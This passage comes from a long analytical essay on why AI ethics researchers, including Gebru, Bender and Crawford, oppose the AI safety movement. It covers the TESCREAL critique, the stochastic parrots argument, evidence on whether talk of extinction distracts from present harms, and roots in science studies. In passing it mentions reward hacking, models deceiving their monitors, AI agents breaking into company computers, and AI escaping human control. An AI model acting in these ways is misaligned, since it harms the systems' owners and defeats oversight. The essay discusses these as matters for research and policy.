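Gebru and Torres also trace the bundle's funding. Their evidence, according to Globaia, includes more than $1.6 million from Thiel to Yudkowsky's institute and early investments in DeepMind by Thiel, Musk and Tallinn. According to Jaiswal, Gebru and Torres say current and former billionaires have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle. This seems too high for gifts alone, since even Coefficient Giving has given away only about $8 billion, so the total would have to include investments or promises.

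Their explanation starts with ideology, though, rather than money. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's page about the paper, traces the values behind the pursuit of AGI to "the Anglo-American eugenics tradition". In this account, the ideology gives rich people a reason to fund AGI, and their money makes the ideology powerful. Gebru also thinks the ideology is flattering to them. She told the Truthdig audience that they never have to stop being billionaires to follow it, and that it lets Musk treat racial discrimination in his factory as a small matter compared with the survival of humanity.

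By her own account, she also objected to the ideas before the money. More than ten years before the 2023 event, someone described effective altruism to her, and she said it "rubbed me the wrong way" because it seemed abstract and remote from real communities. Someone else then told her that even a minute chance of extinction by AI mattered more than anything else, which she found ridiculous. The people who believed this were on the fringe then, and she could avoid them, but by 2023 they had become so prominent in AI funding and companies that she felt they were "preventing me from doing my job".

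If she remembered this correctly, she disliked the ideas first and could no longer ignore them once they had money behind them. She said much the same of Goertzel, whom she had heard of but had not bothered to read because he had little influence in her part of the field. But she was looking back in the middle of a bitter dispute, and may have remembered her early irritation as stronger than it was.

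### Does the label fit?

The best-known reply, *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* by the writer Ozy Brennan, compares Yudkowsky with the investor Marc Andreessen, both of whom Gebru and Torres label “TESCREAL”. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, whereas Andreessen thinks people who delay AI will be responsible for deaths it could have prevented.

Brennan accepts that the two men share some unusual assumptions, such as that AI will largely decide the future and that humanity's intelligent descendants should spread across the stars. Republicans and Democrats likewise share a belief in elections, which would surprise a medieval peasant. But Brennan says Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held all seven. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman or settle other galaxies.

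Gebru and Torres partly anticipate this. Jaiswal reports that they do not claim everyone who works on AGI shares the ideologies. At the Truthdig event, Torres divided the movement into people who think AGI will probably be safe and people who expect it to kill everyone, and said both groups want the same high-tech utopia. Gebru remarked that the last four letters of the acronym need not involve transhumanism. Some people have also accepted the label. Andreessen once called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile, according to Torres's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (2023).

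The label is useful for describing a vision of the future, but it is a poor guide to who is to blame for the race to build AGI. Yudkowsky may have accidentally helped to start that race, since DeepMind's founders won Thiel's backing after an event that Yudkowsky's institute had helped to create. But he campaigns for a ban, so he is hardly in the same position as people who fund the work it would prohibit.

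Brennan's reply deals mostly with Torres's other writings and largely does not address the evidence about eugenics. It ends by attacking Torres's wish to halt technological innovation and economic growth, but Torres could be wrong about both and still be right about the history of AGI.

### What the ancestry shows

Even conclusive proof that the idea of AGI descends from eugenics would not show that AGI is impossible or worthless. Drawing that conclusion would be the genetic fallacy, which is judging an idea by its origin. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also pioneered correlation and regression, which ethics researchers now use to detect discrimination. They would be foolish to give up these methods because of what he believed.

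The ideal of a general machine also has other origins. Raji and colleagues trace it partly to the General Problem Solver. Allen Newell and his colleagues described that program in 1959 and hoped it would lead to a general theory of problem solving. Gebru thinks early AI also had eugenicist undertones, but the direct link she found was to the 2007 book. That link is better evidence about the people who popularized the name "AGI" than about the much older ambition.

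People can still use history to decide where to look for mistakes. Eugenicists ranked human beings on a single scale and treated those at the top as more valuable. If people who want AGI make the same assumption, they are wrong for the same reasons. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, reported that the movement's trial scoring system subtracted points from a candidate with an average IQ of 100 and awarded them only above 120. That system is stronger evidence of the assumption than anything Galton wrote, but it concerns how some effective altruists valued people and doesn't show whether an AI could escape human control.

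The argument may therefore be a weak criticism of AI risk but still explain the hostility well. A researcher who thinks a colleague has overestimated a probability can disagree amicably. But if she studies racism and thinks the colleague belongs to a movement descended from eugenics, politeness may seem like complicity, whether the colleague's funding comes from Moskovitz or the National Science Foundation.

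### Stochastic parrots in 2026

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argued in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that language models do not understand language. Gebru left Google over the paper, which Mitchell co-wrote under a pseudonym. They defined a language model as a system trained to predict strings of text, such as the next word in a sentence. Such a model learns which words tend to go together, but in their view it has access only to the form of language and not to its meaning. They therefore compared it to a "stochastic" parrot, one that picks its phrases by chance.

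Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller had explained the reasoning in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands message each other through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns, and starts answering in place of one of them. It does well at small talk. Then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick, so it cannot connect the words to anything and gives useless advice.

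By late 2026, AI systems were passing tests much harder than casual conversation. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes the AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP that Anthropic and OpenAI released that November. The problem, which concerns the limits of computation, had been open since the late 1970s. A computer can check versions of both proofs step by step, and the models could not have copied a human solution because none existed. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra successfully controlled a simulated humanoid in 61 of 100 test episodes.

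A defender of the parrot argument could reasonably say that a system without understanding should be good at formal proofs, because a proof is only an arrangement of symbols. This defense does not cover the robot, or the agents that broke into companies' computers. Their commands had to have the right effects on real, unfamiliar machines, which is the kind of situation in which the octopus was supposed to fail.

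A better reply is that developers no longer train models only to predict text. Current models also learn from whether their code runs and their answers are correct, and many learn from images. The systems Bender and colleagues wrote about lacked most of this training. But they also warned that pursuing ever-larger models could draw effort away from real progress in language understanding. That warning has held up poorly, because today's models were developed from the large models they criticized. People who still use "stochastic parrot" to mean that AI cannot solve new problems are mistaken.

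Much of the paper does not depend on what models can do. If understanding means having experiences, or intending to tell somebody something, a correct proof does not show that a model understands. The argument also matters for responsibility, because a chatbot that gives a voter the wrong deadline cannot be held responsible, and someone has to decide whether its maker should be. Such mistakes were still common in October 2026, when seven chatbots gave wrong or outdated answers to 14% of questions about voting logistics, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*.

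Bender and colleagues also objected that training data from the internet favours the views of people who already have power, and that developers collect too much of it to document properly. They asked whether it was fair for English models to add to the climate change that harms people in the Maldives and Sudan, when nobody was building comparable models in Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. A more capable model may speak those languages better, but people would still have to decide who should bear the harms and whose values the model should follow.

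### Does AI safety need the concept?

Most of the practical work in AI safety does not need the idea of general intelligence. Reward hacking can happen in a program that only plays a video game. Researchers can test separately whether a model can break into a server, deceive its monitor or help someone make a biological weapon. These tests have defined tasks, as Raji and colleagues recommend. The case for worrying about Mythos 5 was based on what it did to an open-source project, and would hold even if everyone agreed that AGI was a meaningless term.

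Some arguments about extinction depend on AI having a broad range of skills, and perhaps on those skills reinforcing one another, but they do not require a single quantity like g. An AI that could hack but not plan, persuade people or recover from setbacks would have trouble taking over the world, unless it worked with other systems that could. The theory of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, also assumes that skill at AI research would lead to skill at many other things.

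Dropping the word would not remove the engineering objection, however. Testers can check for the dangers they have thought of, but a model may have others. Good results on a hundred safety tests therefore do not prove that a model is safe, for much the same reason that good results on ImageNet did not prove that a computer could see. AI safety researchers who want to stop the development of more powerful systems could use this argument themselves.

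### The companies that want AGI

The objection to AGI applies just as much to people with little interest in AI safety. Meta released Galactica and Microsoft boasted about progress towards "general AI", and neither company's interest in AI came from effective altruism. *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* (Hendrix, 2025) notes that many AI researchers treat AGI as an explicit or implicit goal, although some experts at Meta and Anthropic quibble with the term. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* calls the US government the "chief enabler" of the race under both Biden and Trump.

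Ethics researchers do attack the companies, as you would expect if they sincerely object to AGI. DAIR's page on the TESCREAL paper begins with big technology companies "throwing money" at AGI. Gebru and Torres also complain that AI safety lets companies present themselves as protectors of humanity while they make unsafe products. That complaint could apply to OpenAI or Anthropic, but not to Yudkowsky's institute, which sells no AI and wants governments to stop anyone from building AGI.

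According to Brennan, Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, possibly a permanent one. If Torres and Gebru objected only to building AGI, they might have treated Yudkowsky as an awkward ally. They put him in the same bundle as Andreessen because they think both men want the same posthuman future, so they object to his values more than his policy.

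## The objection that present harms are neglected

AI ethics researchers often complain that AI safety neglects the people AI already hurts. Their empirical claim is that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from present harms, meaning those that AI systems already in use do to identifiable people. Their moral claim is that these victims should come first. Many critics also have a grievance. They warned about present harms for years, and they say that people who now get a hearing ignored or belittled them. Surveys and counts of papers can test the empirical claim, but they can't settle the moral claim or the grievance.

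### Crawford's essay

The complaint predates most AI safety funding. Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, made it in June 2016 in the New York Times article *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* (Crawford, 2016). She called fears of superintelligent machines "hand-wringing" and a distraction from existing problems. Google's photo app had labelled pictures of black people as gorillas. The news organisation ProPublica had found that software for predicting reoffending was twice as likely to wrongly flag black defendants as high-risk as it was white defendants. Judges could do little to check how the software scored defendants, because the company kept its formulas secret.

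In a closing passage that Boing Boing reprinted, she wrote that the people worrying most loudly were affluent white men, for whom the biggest threat was perhaps "an artificially intelligent apex predator". She wrote that "the threats are here" for people who already faced bias.

Crawford did mention that the warnings had "attracted millions of dollars", but as a sign of how much attention they were getting. She named Musk as one of the people issuing warnings, without discussing his donations. AI safety still had little money in 2016, so the hundreds of millions of dollars it later received can't have created this objection, though they may have made people angrier. That same year, Crawford and Calo argued in *There is a blind spot in AI research* that fears about the future were distracting researchers too.

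Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* (2017) replied that such arguments, "however valid", missed what worried Bostrom. His book did not assume that a breakthrough was close. His view that superintelligence would be an enormous problem whenever it came was compatible with Crawford's view of what deserved attention now.

### The reply to the pause letter

On March 31, 2023, three days after the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter, Gebru, Bender and two colleagues responded with *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause” letter*. They complained that the letter addressed "none of the ongoing harms", which they listed as the exploitation of workers and theft of data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

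They then attacked the letter's ideas, calling longtermism "a dangerous ideology". They said the institute generally favoured a future in which enhanced "posthumans" colonize space and create trillions of digital people. They also pointed out that a footnote in the letter listed eugenics as only "potentially catastrophic", although eugenicists had already done great harm.

Much of the rest of the objection concerns accountability. Gebru and colleagues argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" makes people forget that companies build these systems and choose how to use them. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and answer for their products' outputs. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, such as gig workers, artists, and the workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering a model's outputs.

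The statement doesn't mention who funded the institute. It describes Musk as one of the world's richest men, but names him only as a signatory. Its only complaint about funding is that academics enjoying an "AI summer" are "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley". That would include many computer scientists with no interest in AI safety. Gebru and colleagues also blame the race to build larger models on the "profit motive" of companies, not of philanthropists.

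Gebru and colleagues could have published almost the same reply if a public science agency had paid for the pause letter, so they evidently had reasons for hostility besides the donors. But they also objected to the donors. Gebru had published an article about them in Wired four months earlier, and Mitchell told Reuters that the letter benefited the institute's supporters. The reply was a short public statement and may not have included all their objections.

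In the statement, Gebru and colleagues also agreed with the letter's call for ways to identify synthetic media, noting that they had proposed this in 2021. They wrote that the institute's views did not surprise them, but that they were "dismayed" by how many computing professionals had signed and by the favourable press coverage. It probably hurt to see colleagues and reporters applaud a letter that shared some of their recommendations but ignored the harms they had documented.

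### Does reading about extinction distract people?

By 2023 the empirical claim had spread well beyond AI ethics. That June, a *Nature* editorial told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* reports that the editorial concluded that "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk were not constructive.

Häggström points out that attention to one subject can hurt or help a related one. Suppose newspapers run 100 stories a year on the dangers of AI, half about extinction and half about present harms. If they have room for only 100, every extra story about extinction replaces one about present harms. But if alarm about extinction leads editors to run 200 stories, 120 of them about extinction, coverage of present harms rises from 50 stories to 80, even though its share falls from 50% to 40%.

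Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how such narratives affect readers. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm. In the later experiments they also rated how likely the harm was within ten years and how much it would matter.

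The headlines about extinction worked, in the sense that they made people take extinction more seriously. They raised ratings of AI's ability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their effect on views of immediate harms was less clear:

| Rating of immediate harms | Change in the earlier experiment | Change in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
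| AI's ability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (P = 0.00) | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |

A P value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines had none, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At that threshold, three or four of them would pass by chance even if all were false, so the values in the table include a correction for this.

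Only one result favours the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42. This fall narrowly missed the threshold, and the larger third experiment found a small change in the other direction. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than extinction, whichever headlines they had read.

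Other evidence about the public supports this. Häggström describes a 2023 experiment by Friedrich in which people who first encountered AI safety concerns became more willing to support work on AI ethics problems. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public action, and that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, warnings of extinction draw rather little public attention away from present harms.

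But many critics worry more about politicians, journalists and donors than about ordinary readers. A survey participant can rate both extinction and discrimination eight out of ten, but politicians have limited time for AI. Five headlines may also affect readers less than years of news coverage. The control group had probably seen many warnings about extinction during 2023, so the experiments could measure only the effect of a few more.

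### Attention and grants in 2023

A review that Grunewald published in late 2023 addresses the critics' worry more directly. It covered what happened to AI ethics after that spring's warnings about extinction, and Häggström reads it as evidence of a substantial net increase in attention and resources. Grunewald worked in AI governance and leaned towards the safety side, but most of the evidence was public.

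Google searches for well-known ethics researchers and organisations mostly held steady or rose. Grunewald also tried to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from that of interest in AI generally. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3 standard deviations, while searches about copyright fell by 0.3 and searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

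Some ethics organisations also got larger grants. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League a five-year grant of $570,000, and in August 2023 it added a three-year grant of $1.33 million, about four times as much per year. Ford's support for Gebru's institute, DAIR, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000.

The political evidence was mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the most powerful models, and the League's founder, Joy Buolamwini, called it "quite comprehensive". Britain's AI Safety Summit, held days later, gave more support to the critics. Three of its four discussions of risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with those issues.

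ChatGPT had made almost everything about AI more popular, so these gains don't show that fear of extinction helped AI ethics. Foundations also take months to decide on grants, so any harm might have appeared later. Still, the review makes it hard to argue that AI ethics collapsed when the risk of extinction became front-page news.

### What researchers publish

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) argue that AI safety has overshadowed AI ethics "through political and monetary influence" and ignores harm to Black people. To look for neglect in the research itself, they had language models classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. They counted a paper as safety if it was mainly about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and as ethics if it was mainly about harms to people and groups.

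| Papers | 2020 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 | 2.9 times |
| AI safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) | 38 times |
| AI ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) | 3.8 times |
| Ethics papers focused on race | 17 (0.2%) | 69 (0.3%) | 4.1 times |

Safety papers overtook ethics papers in 2025, but ethics was growing too. The number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled while the conferences nearly tripled in size. Silva and Oduro describe the ethics share as between 5% and 7% throughout, but by their own counts it was higher in 2025 than in 2020. The two fields' combined share rose from 5.1% of papers to 12.4%, so safety's gain came from other subjects rather than ethics.

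Ethics looks weaker at the mainstream conferences, where its share fell from a temporary high to 4.2% in 2025. Silva and Oduro's figures imply an average of 4.1% there over the six years, so the share must have been lower in some earlier years.

AI ethics may still have lost something to AI safety. It might have grown tenfold if AI safety had never existed, and some of the students who now study how to break a model's safeguards might have studied discrimination instead. Researchers could test this by following individual careers, or by comparing departments that received safety grants with similar ones that did not, but nobody seems to have done either.

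Silva and Oduro found that 11% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Their definitions explain part of this gap. They defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups, so most ethics papers were bound to mention some. They also did not count catastrophic risk on its own as harm to people, so an abstract about preventing human extinction could count as mentioning none.

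Safety papers seldom concerned catastrophe either. Only 28 of the 2,182 (1.3%) were mainly about control, deception, dangerous capabilities or biological weapons, while 72% were about interpretability, alignment training or red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Safety researchers publish much of their work on catastrophe outside these conferences, so the figure of 28 understates how much the field has produced. But the papers that did appear there mostly neglected present victims in favour of technical questions about models, rather than extinction.

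The results on race are more damaging. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Silva and Oduro admit that this is partly because their rules put most work on social bias in the ethics category, so they also recorded the vocabulary of every abstract. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described racial harm as a matter of safety. Yet some of the others found that safety measures themselves caused the harm. Alignment training and filters for toxic language, for example, disadvantaged speakers of African American English. Safety researchers can hardly treat the side effects of their own methods as another field's problem.

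This narrow definition of safety also affects what companies promise. Most leading developers publish frameworks that list the dangers that would lead them to restrict a model, usually weapons, hacking and loss of control. According to Silva and Oduro, most of these frameworks don't list discrimination. Nvidia and Cohere are exceptions, and Nvidia requires an ethics committee to review cases of unlawful discrimination "at scale". Companies may handle discrimination under other policies, so its absence from these frameworks doesn't prove they ignore it.

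Silva and Oduro checked their labels against those of a second language model. The two sets of labels agreed fairly well on whether an abstract mentioned harm to people (a kappa of 0.70) and less well on whether a paper's main concern was really safety or ethics (0.46). The exact totals are therefore uncertain, though a 38-fold increase is too large to be the result of labelling errors.

### Do actual victims come first?

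The moral claim would remain even if talk of extinction had never cost AI ethics a dollar. It goes roughly like this:

1. AI systems are harming real people now, and we often know how to stop the harm.
2. People should help actual victims before they guard against disasters that may never happen.
3. So present harms should come before extinction.

Most people find the second step intuitive. A town will spend a fortune to rescue one trapped miner, even if spending the same money on safety equipment would save several miners later. Some present harms are also injustices. Tawana Petty of the Algorithmic Justice League gave the example of false arrests in Detroit after facial recognition systems misidentified people. Someone wrongly arrested is owed more than help, because the police and perhaps the software's maker wronged them. Nobody yet has a similar complaint against the maker of an AI that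 might kill everyone.

The second step is too strong as a general rule, though. Cities inspect buildings for fire risk while other people are homeless, and few critics would want them to stop. Extinction would also kill the people whom AI ethics researchers most want to protect. Whether those people should care more about a biased algorithm or a rogue AI depends partly on how likely a rogue AI is, so the moral claim can't be entirely separated from the dispute about evidence.

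Tegmark, of the Future of Life Institute, answered Petty in June 2023 in Democracy Now!'s *Artificial Intelligence “Godfathers” Call for Regulation*. He said that choosing between the two risks was like stopping work on cancer prevention "because it distracts from stroke prevention". This is a good answer for a whole society, which can pay for both, but it helps less when someone has to choose, such as a doctoral student deciding what to study or a regulator deciding what to do first.

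Tegmark also said that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". That would be equally true if a large asteroid caused the extinction. To show that extinction by AI deserves priority, he would also need to show that it is likely enough and that work on it would help. Otherwise the remark could be used to justify postponing action on discrimination for as long as extinction remained possible. Tegmark himself urged people to work on both discrimination and extinction risk.

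### Disrespect

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023 and began to warn that AI might take over. He said on CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, Whittaker said she heard this as "Those aren't existential to me." She called his interviews a "redemption tour" and said he "didn't really show up" when Gebru, Mitchell and others were taking risks to oppose the companies. According to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2023), Mitchell, who lost her job at Google soon after Gebru, was also upset that Hinton had not used his position to speak out. She called it a "privilege" to skip over present harms and worry about something further off.

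Anger at Hinton is hard to blame on AI safety's donors. Google had employed him for a decade, and he said he had only recently changed his mind about the danger. Whittaker did bring up his millions of dollars and his investments in AI companies, so his wealth bothered her, but that wealth had nothing to do with donors like Moskovitz and Tallinn. She and Mitchell both complained about his beliefs and his behavior towards colleagues.

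The complaint was fairer to some people than to others. Petty told Democracy Now! that mostly white men in the technology industry had not listened to the women who had warned about AI for years. Yoshua Bengio, on the same programme, called such accusations "just false". He had worked on a declaration on responsible AI, created a human rights department at his research centre and pushed for a major AI conference to meet in Africa. Petty also said that ethics researchers had always been willing to cooperate, and that companies had responded by firing them. She was right about Gebru and Mitchell, but Google had fired them, not an AI safety organisation, so some of the anger at AI safety may really be anger at Google.

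Ordinary vocabulary can also cause offence. Bristow and colleagues point out that calling discrimination a "near-term" problem can make people who study it sound short-sighted. Using "safety" to refer only to extinction implies that biased policing isn't a safety matter for the people police stop. Bristow and colleagues also report that some people on the safety side have called ethics researchers' concerns "pet issues" and that others have gloated about their own press coverage.

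### Complaints from the safety side

Safety researchers feel insulted too. They object, in the list compiled by Bristow and colleagues, that critics call their fears a "fetish" and language models "spicy autocorrect", and that people who raise the alarm in good faith suffer for it socially and professionally. Hoes and Gilardi's finding was good news for them, but Hoes caused offence by announcing it on Twitter as a finding about "sci-fi doom". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, accepted the finding but called her phrase "beyond obnoxious".

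Häggström expected to find researchers in each field telling those in the other to be quiet, but found that these demands came "overwhelmingly" from the ethics side. The safety researchers he knew almost never objected to ethics work. His own sympathies are with AI safety, though, and people who already have the public's attention have less reason to ask others to give it up. Researchers can also show contempt for another field by ignoring it, which would leave little trace in the literature he searched.

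Safety researchers also complain of being misrepresented, and Silva and Oduro's use of quotations is an example. They quote Hinton as telling Rolling Stone that superintelligence is "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Häggström points out that the sentence went on to say that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". Silva and Oduro also quote Tegmark's remark that other issues would cease to matter after extinction, but leave out his statement, moments earlier, that he strongly supported everything Petty had said. They report correctly that both men ranked extinction first, but the shortened quotations omit that both also wanted action on present harms.

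If disrespect were the main cause of the rift, critics should be angriest at people who belittled or ignored them, and fairly friendly to people who fear extinction but take present harms seriously. The anger at Hinton fits this explanation. The accusations Bengio faced fit it less well, given his record. Crawford's essay also fits poorly, because she called extinction a distraction four years before Google pushed out Gebru. Gebru's treatment may explain why the exchanges of 2023 became so personal, but not where the objection came from.

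Disrespect is also hard to separate from ideas, because someone who thinks extinction matters more than discrimination can hardly say so without offending people who study discrimination. Hinton's remarks are a small test of this, because he gave the same ranking on CNN and in Rolling Stone but also called for urgent action on bias in Rolling Stone. If his manner were the problem, the Rolling Stone version should have caused less anger. Silva and Oduro quoted that version without the call for action and criticized the ranking. They may have been saving space, but the ranking alone seems to have offended them.

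## The roots of AI ethics in science studies and critical theory

Many objections to AI safety predate its funding, and some predate the field itself. They come from scholars in science and technology studies (STS), which took shape in the 1970s, and in critical theory, which began with a group of German philosophers in the 1930s and now includes feminist and critical race scholarship. Most of these scholars wrote about technologies such as bridges, photocopiers and search engines. If their ideas already imply what critics later said about AI safety, we can explain why the critics disagreed with it without referring to its donors, though the donors could still help explain why the disagreement became so hostile.

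### From bridges to search engines

The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that machines and buildings can settle who has power over whom. His most famous example was a set of low bridges on Long Island, which he said the planner Robert Moses had designed to keep out buses, and with them poor and black New Yorkers. The sociologist Bernward Joerges later cast doubt on the story, because buses were not allowed on those roads anyway. Winner's better example is the mechanical tomato harvester developed at the University of California. It worked well and cut costs, but only big farms could afford it. The number of growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and some 32,000 jobs disappeared. A reader of Winner would ask who gains from an AI that does exactly what its owners want. Safety researchers tend to count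 such an AI as a success, while Gebru and her colleagues worry about the few companies that would own it.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox, filmed people struggling with a photocopier with a computerised help system. Its designers assumed that users follow a plan, so the system inferred what people were doing from the few actions it could detect, such as pressing a button. It couldn't hear them wondering aloud what had gone wrong, and it often gave the right instruction for the wrong situation. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), Suchman concluded that people use plans as rough guides and work out the rest as they go. AI safety theorists often imagine an agent that plans how to reach a goal, and Suchman's readers would probably doubt that a machine could do this in the real world. The agents of 2026 count against that doubt, since they found their way around unfamiliar computer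 systems. Her readers would also look for the people behind the machine, as Gebru and colleagues did in their reply to the pause letter.

In *Situated Knowledges* (1988), Donna Haraway, a historian of science, attacked the "god trick" of claiming to see everything from nowhere. She thought that people always know things from a particular position, and that researchers become more objective by admitting theirs. Her view leads to the complaint that a small and unusual group is deciding what threatens "humanity". But Haraway also warned against assuming that oppressed people automatically see more clearly, so her argument also applies to the people making this complaint.

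Philip Agre did his doctorate in AI at MIT. He recalled in *Toward a Critical Technical Practice* (1997) that his training had made it hard for him to read philosophy or sociology as anything but a vague description of a mechanism someone might build. He found that his colleagues listened to criticism only when it came with a working program. He wanted engineers to keep building things while questioning the assumptions behind their work. His argument gives readers a reason to be suspicious when safety researchers turn a dispute about justice into the technical problem of "alignment".

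Alison Adam applied feminist philosophy to AI in *Artificial Knowing* (1998). Philosophers often write about knowledge using the formula "S knows that p", in which S could be anybody. Adam asked who S was in practice. The well-known AI system Soar, for example, grew out of experiments on how people solve logic puzzles, and the subjects were mostly young, technically educated American students, probably all men. Her argument leads to the objection that "general" intelligence is one group's idea of intelligence. Suchman later took up the question about S, and an article in Tech Policy Press uses it to ask "safety for whom?" The article quotes Vice President Kamala Harris, who asked around the time of Britain's 2023 AI summit whether deepfake photographs are not "existential" for a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with them.

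Two more recent books are about race. Safiya Noble began *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) with a Google search for "black girls" that had returned mostly pornography. She blamed Google for selling advertising while presenting its results as neutral information. In *Race After Technology* (2019), Ruha Benjamin coined the phrase "the New Jim Code" for technology that reproduces old inequalities while seeming fairer than the people it replaces. Someone who has learned from these books to see existing systems as dangerous is likely to object when others say the danger lies in the future.

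Once you know what a critic said, you can easily find similar views in an old book, so these matches are weaker evidence than a prediction would have been. But some of the links are direct: Bender, Gebru and their colleagues cited Benjamin in the stochastic parrots paper, and Ahmed and her colleagues took the term "epistemic culture" from the STS scholar Karin Knorr Cetina. Winner, Suchman, Haraway, Agre and Adam published their works before Yudkowsky founded his institute, so no AI safety donor can have provoked those works.

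The books explain the hostility toward AI safety less well. Suchman worked at Xerox for about 20 years, and Agre hoped to reform AI from inside. Both criticized engineers sharply without treating them as enemies.

### The quarrel over nanotechnology

In the 2000s, philosophers had much the same argument about speculation, this time about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre. Enthusiasts expected it to bring implants that read thoughts, machines that could build almost anything from atoms, and an end to ageing. A field called nanoethics formed to discuss what such inventions would mean. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) argued that much of this discussion was a mistake.

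Nordmann, a philosopher of science, thought the ethicists used a sleight of hand to turn remote possibilities into demands for immediate action. For example, it is reasonable to say that if we could stop ageing, withholding the treatment might be as bad as murder. But the "if" then drops out, and anyone who doubts today's research on ageing is accused of letting people die.

He thought this was credulous. He also thought it was wasteful, because "ethical concern is a scarce resource". While philosophers debated mind-reading, few discussed deep-brain stimulation, in which electrodes inside the brain relieve tremors and severe depression but can alter a patient's mood. He also argued that nobody can properly judge an "enhanced" humanity, because our standards come from the kind of people we are now. He complained that the "predominantly white male community" of transhumanists mostly wanted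 to live longer, jump further and process more information. Nine years later, Crawford made a similar remark about people worried about superintelligence.

One of Nordmann's targets was Bostrom, who had written in 2006 that it was a big assumption that there would be no human-level AI in 2050. He thought people should therefore consider the possibility that intelligent machines would arrive within 50 years. Nordmann replied that being unable to rule something out is no reason to take it seriously, and compared the argument to creationists' demand that biologists prove evolution beyond doubt. This was a little unfair, because Bostrom had asked only that people consider the possibility. Nordmann's reply has also aged badly, because twenty years after Bostrom wrote, AI systems are proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

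Nordmann's criticism of a more precise forecast was partly right. Participants at a workshop had noted that paralysed patients with brain implants could spell out about five letters a minute, up from far fewer in 2002, and that at this rate of progress they might match the speed of natural speech by 2020. He answered that no existing trend led from such devices to anything like speech. In 2023, *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* reported a patient communicating at 62 words a minute, roughly 60 times as fast as in 2006, though natural conversation runs at about 160. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026) reported that another patient used an implant at home for nearly two years, averaging 56 words a minute, and kept a full-time job. The forecast was too optimistic about the date but not absurd. Nordmann was right on a different point, since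 these devices decode a patient's attempts to speak and do not read thoughts.

He accepted some warnings about the future. He approved of how people had handled global warming, because they first checked that the trend was real and then looked for ways to stop it. He also accepted that critics should examine a far-off vision if researchers were already using it to justify their work. By that standard, AGI is a proper subject for ethics today, since OpenAI and other companies spend enormous sums trying to build it. The break-ins of 2026 also give people a present trend to check. His approach would still rule out detailed ethical debate about trillions of digital people in other galaxies.

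### Who paid for nanoethics

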